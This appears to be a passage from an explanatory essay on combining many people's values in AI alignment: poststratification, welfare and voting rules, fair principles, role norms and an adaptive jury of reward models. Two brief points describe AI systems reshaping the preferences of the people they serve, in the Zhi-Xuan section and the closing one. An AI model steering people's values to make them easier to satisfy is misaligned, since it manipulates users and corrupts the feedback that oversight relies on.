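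Some evaluators also answer far more questions than others. A pooled model counts answers, so someone who makes 200 comparisons has roughly 20 times the influence of someone who makes ten. A hierarchical model with a Normal population estimates the population mean by giving person j a weight proportional to

1 / (t² + V_j)

where t² is the variance between people and V_j is the sampling variance of that person's raw estimate. In the earlier example about warm replies, t² was 0.25, and V was about 1.0 for ten comparisons and 0.05 for 200. The weights are then 0.8 and 3.3, so the busier evaluator counts about four times as much. If t² were 2.5, the busier evaluator would count only 1.4 times as much, because even a perfect measurement of one person reveals little about a population that varies so widely.

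These weights give the most precise estimate of the mean as long as the number of questions people answer is unrelated to what they value. If people who enjoy chatting with a machine answer more questions, the estimated mean shifts towards their values.

### Reweighting the sample

Opinion pollsters correct for unrepresentative samples with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). The regression step fits a hierarchical model to estimate the average value in each cell, meaning each combination of characteristics such as age and education. The poststratification step then averages the cells according to their size in the target population:

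target mean = Σ_c (N_c / N) × θ_c

where θ_c is the estimate for cell c, N_c is the number of people in the target population who belong to that cell, and N is the size of the whole target population.

The table applies this to an invented sample of 1,000 evaluators and their liking for a chatbot that behaves like a friend.

| Cell | Estimated value | Share of sample | Share of users | Share of citizens |
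|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, degree | +0.8 | 50% | 40% | 15% |
| Under 40, no degree | +0.5 | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| 40 or over, degree | +0.2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40 or over, no degree | −1.0 | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Weighted average | | +0.52 | +0.41 | −0.12 |

Users on average want a friendly chatbot and citizens on average don't, although the estimate for each cell is the same in both calculations.

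The citizens' average depends heavily on the last cell, which contains only 50 of the evaluators. If the analyst also divided people by country and religion, many cells would contain two or three people, or nobody. The regression step fills these gaps by shrinking each cell's estimate towards those of similar cells, which can understate how much a minority's view differs. If shrinkage moved the last cell's estimate from −1.0 to −0.6, the citizens' average would rise just above zero.

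MRP also assumes that the people who answered are like the others in their cell. A 60-year-old who signs up to rate chatbots may feel differently about them from a neighbour of the same age and education who avoids them. Because demographics explained little of what PRISM's participants asked for, reweighting by demographics may leave much of a sample's bias in place.

Conitzer and colleagues propose a similar correction inside the training of a chatbot. The developer trains a model ψ to predict how a person with features f would rate reply y to prompt x. The developer then draws up a list of N imaginary people whose features match the target population, and scores each reply by

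r(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f_1, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y))

where W is any rule for combining ratings. If W is the plain average, this is close to poststratification. The method inherits the same weakness, since it can only represent differences that the chosen features capture.

An alternative to correcting the sample afterwards is to recruit a better one. Conitzer and colleagues point to research on choosing members of citizens' assemblies so that they reflect the population. People could also elect evaluators, or delegate their say to someone they trust, who could delegate it further.

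### Choosing the target population

A census can supply the shares for each column of the table, but which column a developer should use is a moral question, and the plausible answers lead to different systems.

Users have an obvious claim to have their values counted because the replies affect them directly. But a chatbot that advises landlords also affects tenants who never use it. Counting only users also favours the existing design, because people the system serves badly tend to stop using it, and then their values no longer count.

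Citizens have a claim when a government adopts a system on their behalf. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives reasons for looking beyond national borders: ideas of justice differ between societies, some widely supported practices are oppressive, and advanced AI may be a global technology that can't easily be divided by country.

Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system will affect. This includes small children and animals, whose interests someone else would have to represent. This starting point doesn't settle how much weight to give people who are affected to very different degrees. A housing office's chatbot affects both a tenant facing eviction and a taxpayer who pays a few pence towards it, but giving them equal weight would be hard to defend.

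Future people will also live with the consequences of today's systems, but no survey can reach them. Gabriel argues that people in the past accepted serious injustices without recognising them, and that the present generation may be making similar mistakes. If so, even a perfectly representative sample of everyone alive would be an unsafe guide for a system that lasts for decades.

### From estimates to one decision

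Some uses don't require a single decision. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes models whose varied answers reflect the spread of views in a population from methods that combine people's preferences into one choice. The first approach suits a model that simulates survey respondents, but a chatbot needs one choice because it must either comply with a request or refuse it.

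Suppose a city must choose one of three policies, X, Y or Z, for the chatbot in its public services. A hierarchical model divides residents into three groups, making up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the population, and estimates how much each group values each policy.

| Policy | Group A (50%) | Group B (30%) | Group C (20%) | Weighted average | Lowest utility | Weighted Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
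| X | 10 | 4 | 1 | **6.4** | 1 | 4.79 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | **5** | 5.00 |
| Z | 7 | 6 | 3 | 5.9 | 3 | **5.64** |

The weighted average multiplies each group's utility by its share and adds the results, so X scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.4 and wins. The worst-off rule ranks policies only by the utility of the group that does worst under each, so Y wins. The weighted Nash product raises each group's utility to the power of its share and multiplies the results. Z scores 7^0.5 × 6^0.3 × 3^0.2 ≈ 5.64, the highest of the three.

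Maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising the weighted average of the logarithms of utility. Raising a group's utility from 1 to 2 therefore counts as much as raising an equally large group's from 5 to 10. The rule favours people with low utility, but unlike the worst-off rule, it allows a small loss to them for a large enough gain to others.

Each rule can give results that seem unfair. Under the weighted average, a small group with very large utilities can outweigh everyone else. Under the worst-off rule, every other resident would lose 5 units so that the worst-off group could gain a hundredth of a unit. The Nash product lies between these two rules, and critics find it too cautious.

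The weighted average and the worst-off rule also depend on the relative size of different groups' utilities, which can't be determined from the choice data. Suppose the analyst halves all of Group A's utilities to correct an overestimate of how strong its preferences are. The weighted averages become 3.9 for X, 3.75 for Y and 4.15 for Z, so Z wins instead of X. The worst-off rule switches from Y to Z. The Nash product still selects Z, since halving one group's utilities reduces every policy's product by the same proportion.

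The Nash product has a different weakness, which is that the winner can depend on where each group's zero is set. Adding 10 to all of Group C's utilities leaves the order of the weighted averages unchanged but makes X the winner under the Nash product, with 7.74 to Z's 7.57. The rule therefore needs a meaningful zero, usually what each group would get if the groups failed to agree. An analyst can't infer that zero from Bradley–Terry choices, or tell from them whether one group's unit is as large as another's. Anyone who uses one of these rules has to defend its assumptions about utility on grounds other than the choices, or at least check whether the winner changes under different assumptions.

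### What people regard as the best compromise

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested which rule matches people's intuitions. They asked American adults to imagine that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals cut waiting times, travel times or costs, or added years of life. One scenario included a proposal that saved the groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit and another that saved each group $51. The first has the higher total, at $203 against $153, but the second has a Nash product 13 times as large.

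When participants chose the "best compromise" from the figures alone, and the proposal with the highest Nash product differed from the one with the highest total, they picked the former in 54 per cent of 216 responses and the latter in 17 per cent. Guessing would give 33 per cent for each. Many people apparently struggled with the raw numbers, because even when both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42 per cent chose it.

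Other participants saw charts that represented each proposal by the area of a shape, the volume of a shape, or both. Area corresponds to the total and volume to the product, so each chart could have nudged people towards one rule. But the proposal selected by the Nash product received between 67 and 76 per cent of responses whether people saw one chart or both. Participants also favoured the Nash product over the worst-off rule and over a version of the total that subtracts a penalty for inequality.

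Moore and colleagues don't think people multiply utilities in their heads. In the main scenarios every outcome was 1, 51 or 101, so participants may simply have rejected proposals that left a group with almost nothing. But the Nash product also matched participants' judgments better than the total did when the team drew outcomes at random from the whole range. The wording may also have mattered, since someone can think one proposal is the best compromise and another is the best decision.

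The choice between the two rules may rarely matter. When Moore and colleagues applied both to the Moral Machine data, the rules gave different results in 89 of 12,600 cases. A system that makes millions of decisions would still meet many such cases. The study also measured only the intuitions of adults in one country about fully specified outcomes. Making those intuitions the standard for everyone would require an argument about whose intuitions count.

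### Personalising within limits

If people want different replies, perhaps a developer shouldn't choose one reply for all of them. Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to a group deciding where to eat. When tastes differ sharply, the group can split up so that the minority doesn't have to eat a meal it would hate. Similarly, a believer and an atheist can each get the kind of comfort they want after a death without either losing anything.

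Ranking replies by the user's predicted preferences works badly when a reply affects someone else, and better personalisation makes the problem worse. If a landlord wants help drafting a threatening letter to a tenant, a model that predicts the landlord's preferences perfectly will rank the most intimidating draft first, because the calculation leaves out the tenant's values.

Defenders of personalisation can accept limits on it. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) sets out the benefits and risks of personalised language models and proposes a policy framework with three tiers of restrictions and requirements. Under such a framework, a user could choose the chatbot's tone but not whether it helps with a threat. People would still have to agree on the limits, so personalisation reduces the number of shared decisions but doesn't eliminate them.

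Personalisation also requires the developer to infer things that users may not want to reveal. In an earlier example, two choices raised from 30 to 87 per cent the probability that a newcomer belonged to a group that prefers religious replies, although the newcomer never mentioned religion. Most of the information came from other people's answers. A user who refuses to rate anything therefore isn't fully protected, because the model can still use those answers to interpret whatever the user types. An employer or a hostile government could misuse such estimates even when they were wrong.

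A developer can reduce this risk by keeping estimates on the user's own device, deleting them after a conversation, or showing them to the user for correction. Asking users directly also helps, and PRISM-X participants found explicit questions more acceptable than inference. But a question about religion during a conversation about grief could feel intrusive, and a developer who infers less will serve some users less well.

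People also face decisions they can't split. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of the United States government adopting one AI system for all its citizens. They add that several systems with different goals may conflict when they interact, and that separate systems may divide people needlessly.

### Choosing a voting rule openly

Pooled training already applies something close to a Borda count, usually without anyone choosing it. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should instead choose a rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's judgments into a collective decision. They expect this to produce fairer systems and wider public acceptance. On factual questions, input from more varied people may also make the system less likely to miss something important.

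The choice matters even when nobody disputes the ballots. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and elects C with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11. In head-to-head comparisons, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The ranked-pairs rule discards the narrowest majority, A's over B, and elects B.

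Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that when there are at least three options, dictatorship is the only rule for combining people's rankings that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. One condition is that if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking places A above B. Another is that the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two. Most practical rules violate the second condition.

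Since no voting rule has every desirable property, a developer has to decide which properties matter most. For chatbots, one that may matter is independence of clones, which means that adding a near-copy of an option doesn't change whether the other options win. Suppose 52 per cent of a group want the Chinese restaurant and 48 per cent the Indian one. If someone lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant separately, its supporters may split 26 to 26, leaving the Indian restaurant with the most first choices. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so the same problem could easily arise when people vote on replies. Instant-runoff voting is independent of clones, but the Borda count isn't.

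A method for combining ratings should also resist strategic answers. If three evaluators would honestly rate a reply 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5. The first evaluator can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way, so the first evaluator gains nothing by exaggerating.

According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many developers take a majority vote on each pair of replies before they fit the reward model. In the idealised case, this implicitly replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. The survey also warns that a chatbot may lack the good voting properties of its reward model, because later training can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour.

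Gabriel's main worry is that this approach can't settle the questions that come before the vote, including who has standing and how to measure what they want. Adding up preferences also ignores how benefits are distributed unless someone adds a principle of fairness. A majority could vote for a chatbot that refuses to help an unpopular minority, and every rule in the example would count those ballots the same as any others.

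Conitzer and colleagues can reply that they treat who takes part as something to decide explicitly. A developer can also exclude options that violate basic rights before anyone votes. Pooled training faces the same objections, but people are less likely to notice them, whereas they can inspect a published rule and campaign to change it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that, in models of alignment with many people, no single objective can satisfy everyone at once. If that is right, a rule isn't faulty just because it disappoints some people.

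### Principles that are fair to people who disagree

Gabriel would have developers begin by looking for principles that people with different moral views could all accept as fair. He argues that they shouldn't search for the true moral theory and build it into machines, because even someone who had found it couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning. Following John Rawls, he takes it as a lasting fact that reasonable people hold different moral views. Building one view into a powerful technology would impose it on people who hold other views, which could become a form of domination.

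Gabriel considers three ways to find principles that people with different values could accept. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. His leading example is human rights. Some people support them because they believe life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state. A hierarchical model can partly test whether such a consensus exists by estimating, for example, whether people differ only in how much they value protection from violence or whether some oppose it.

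The second is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe. He thinks they might also value opportunities for human control and oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. The third is a democratic process of discussion and voting, which can also give principles legitimacy because people have actually endorsed them.

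Principles that people agree on may be too vague to guide decisions. Gabriel reports a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found broad agreement on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what these words meant and how to apply them. Companies had written more of the documents than any other kind of organisation, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation. Human rights have a similar problem, because duties not to harm people have wide support but leave many decisions open. Duties to provide goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

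The veil of ignorance can also lead to different rules, because it removes self-interest but not disagreements about risk. Someone choosing the city's policy from behind the veil has a 50 per cent chance of belonging to Group A, a 30 per cent chance of belonging to Group B and a 20 per cent chance of belonging to Group C. If they want the highest expected utility, as the economist John Harsanyi argued, they would choose X. If they want to avoid the worst outcome, as Rawls's approach suggests, they would choose Y. Someone moderately averse to risk, who judges prospects by the average logarithm of utility, would choose Z.

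Gabriel suggests combining methods, without claiming that any one is sufficient. He wants the process to include everyone willing to cooperate, produce detailed guidance and remain stable once people have seen the results. Behind a veil of ignorance, people would reject a policy that was worse for every group than an alternative, whatever their attitude to risk. Principles may therefore narrow the options to a set that people can accept, and people could then choose among them by vote or negotiation.

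### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether AI should be aligned with preferences. People form preferences from their values, their reasons and the norms around them, and preferences shift with context and over time. Some are adaptations to oppressive conditions. An AI system that maximises preference satisfaction also has an incentive to change a person's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

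They examine a technical argument for averaging utilities, based on a theorem of Harsanyi's. Assume that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the AI system's do too. Assume also that whenever everyone prefers one prospect to another, the system does as well. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum:

U(x) = w_1 U_1(x) + w_2 U_2(x) + … + w_n U_n(x)

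The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be, though Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the theorem's assumptions. They argue that people may have no settled preference between some options, such as two careers that offer different kinds of life, and that rationality doesn't require one. They also doubt that the preferences collected by developers track what is good for people.

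Their alternative is to align each AI system with the norms of its social role, which everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When the person faces a hard choice, it helps them make an informed decision without steering it. It respects their deeper values even when a passing request conflicts with them, and leaves room for those values to change. It also takes other people into account, so it might try to dissuade an angry user from revenge and refuse to harm someone directly. On this view, refusing to write the landlord's threatening letter is part of being a good assistant rather than a restriction added to a system built to please the user.

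They point out that ordinary RLHF is already closer to this than the term "preferences" suggests. Developers often ask evaluators which reply is more helpful or less harmful, and the answers are judgments about a standard. Community Alignment, by contrast, told its annotators to go by their own opinion. A hierarchical model could fit either kind of data, but the individual deviations would be disagreements about what an assistant should do in the first case and differences in what people want for themselves in the second.

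Moving from preferences to norms doesn't end the disagreement, though. People who disagree about abortion will probably also disagree about how a good assistant should answer a question about it. If they can't negotiate a norm, someone still needs a rule for deciding. Even a successful negotiation may reflect who had more bargaining power, and companies that build AI systems can walk away more easily than most of the people affected.

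Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society will have to decide collectively what good assistance is. They answer in part that people need to agree on only one role at a time. A believer and an atheist who disagree about God may well agree that a tax adviser shouldn't preach. Different AI systems can also follow different norms, so no single standard has to cover all of life. A system would still learn each user's preferences, but the norms of its role would govern how it used them.

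### A jury of reward models

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes a way to turn individual estimates into shared decisions. A developer models each member of a jury separately, then looks for replies that score well on a chosen combination of their ratings. The paper leaves open who should sit on the jury. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) develops the idea into a full procedure and adds a way to update the jury as values change. She illustrates the need for updates by imagining that the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 to launch the field of AI had built a system as widely used as today's language models and fixed their own values in it.

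The procedure begins with shared reward functions and personal weights, as in LoRe, but allows the weights to be negative. When a user sends a request, a language model drafts several replies. Each juror's fitted reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because near-copies of a reply don't distort the result.

From time to time, new people answer a small selection of the original questions. The developer keeps the shared functions fixed and estimates only the newcomers' weights, with a penalty that shrinks those weights towards zero rather than towards the population mean. In one version, the oldest jurors then leave, so the jury always consists of people recruited in the last few rounds.

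Each juror casts one ballot regardless of how strongly they feel, so the method doesn't require comparing the strength of different people's preferences. The drawback is that a mild dislike counts as much as a desperate need whenever both produce the same ranking.

Freedman tested the procedure on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. She set by hand their average weights on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Three-quarters of the sixteenth-century group were traditionalists and a quarter were reformers. A language model wrote ten answers to each of three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The fitted reward models ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the simulated people's true values 86 to 91 per cent of the time.

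Freedman then drew juries of 30 and compared four voting rules. When all the jurors came from one century, the same answer won most often under all four rules in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed the three centuries equally, this happened for only one of the three questions. On gender equality, the mixed jury usually elected the sixteenth-century jury's favourite under instant-runoff voting and under a simple count of first choices, but the twentieth-century jury's favourite under the Borda and Copeland rules. The sixteenth-century jurors agreed with one another much more than the others did, which probably helped them under rules that reward first choices. The choice of rule therefore mattered most for the mixed jury, which had the most disagreement and is the kind of jury the procedure is meant to serve.

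The test shows that the parts work together, but it provides little evidence about real people. Freedman built the six moral concerns into both the simulated people and the reward functions, so the functions could represent every difference in values. With real evaluators, a developer would first have to learn the functions from data, and studies of real users have found little or no gain from individual terms.

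Freedman also proves a limit on how far the jury can drift from the population. The distance between them is at most the sum of three errors: the average error in the jurors' estimated values, the error from having a limited number of jurors, and a delay of

(ω − 1) × δ / 2

where ω is the number of recent rounds from which the jury comes and δ is the most that the population's values can change between rounds. With five rounds and a maximum change of 0.02, the delay adds at most 0.04. Using fewer rounds reduces the delay but leaves fewer jurors.

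The bound covers only values that the original reward functions can express. If people came to care about something those functions don't capture, such as the welfare of AI systems, the calculated distance could stay small while the jury ignored the new concern. Refitting the functions would solve this but require the expensive data collection the procedure is designed to avoid.

The procedure also follows changes in values whether or not they are improvements. If a society became more cruel, each new jury would be more cruel too. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people and AI systems shape each other over time, so some changes may come from the AI system itself. A new juror who has used the chatbot for years may approve of its answers partly because of that experience. The procedure would then count the jury's vote as independent support for values the chatbot had helped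 to spread.
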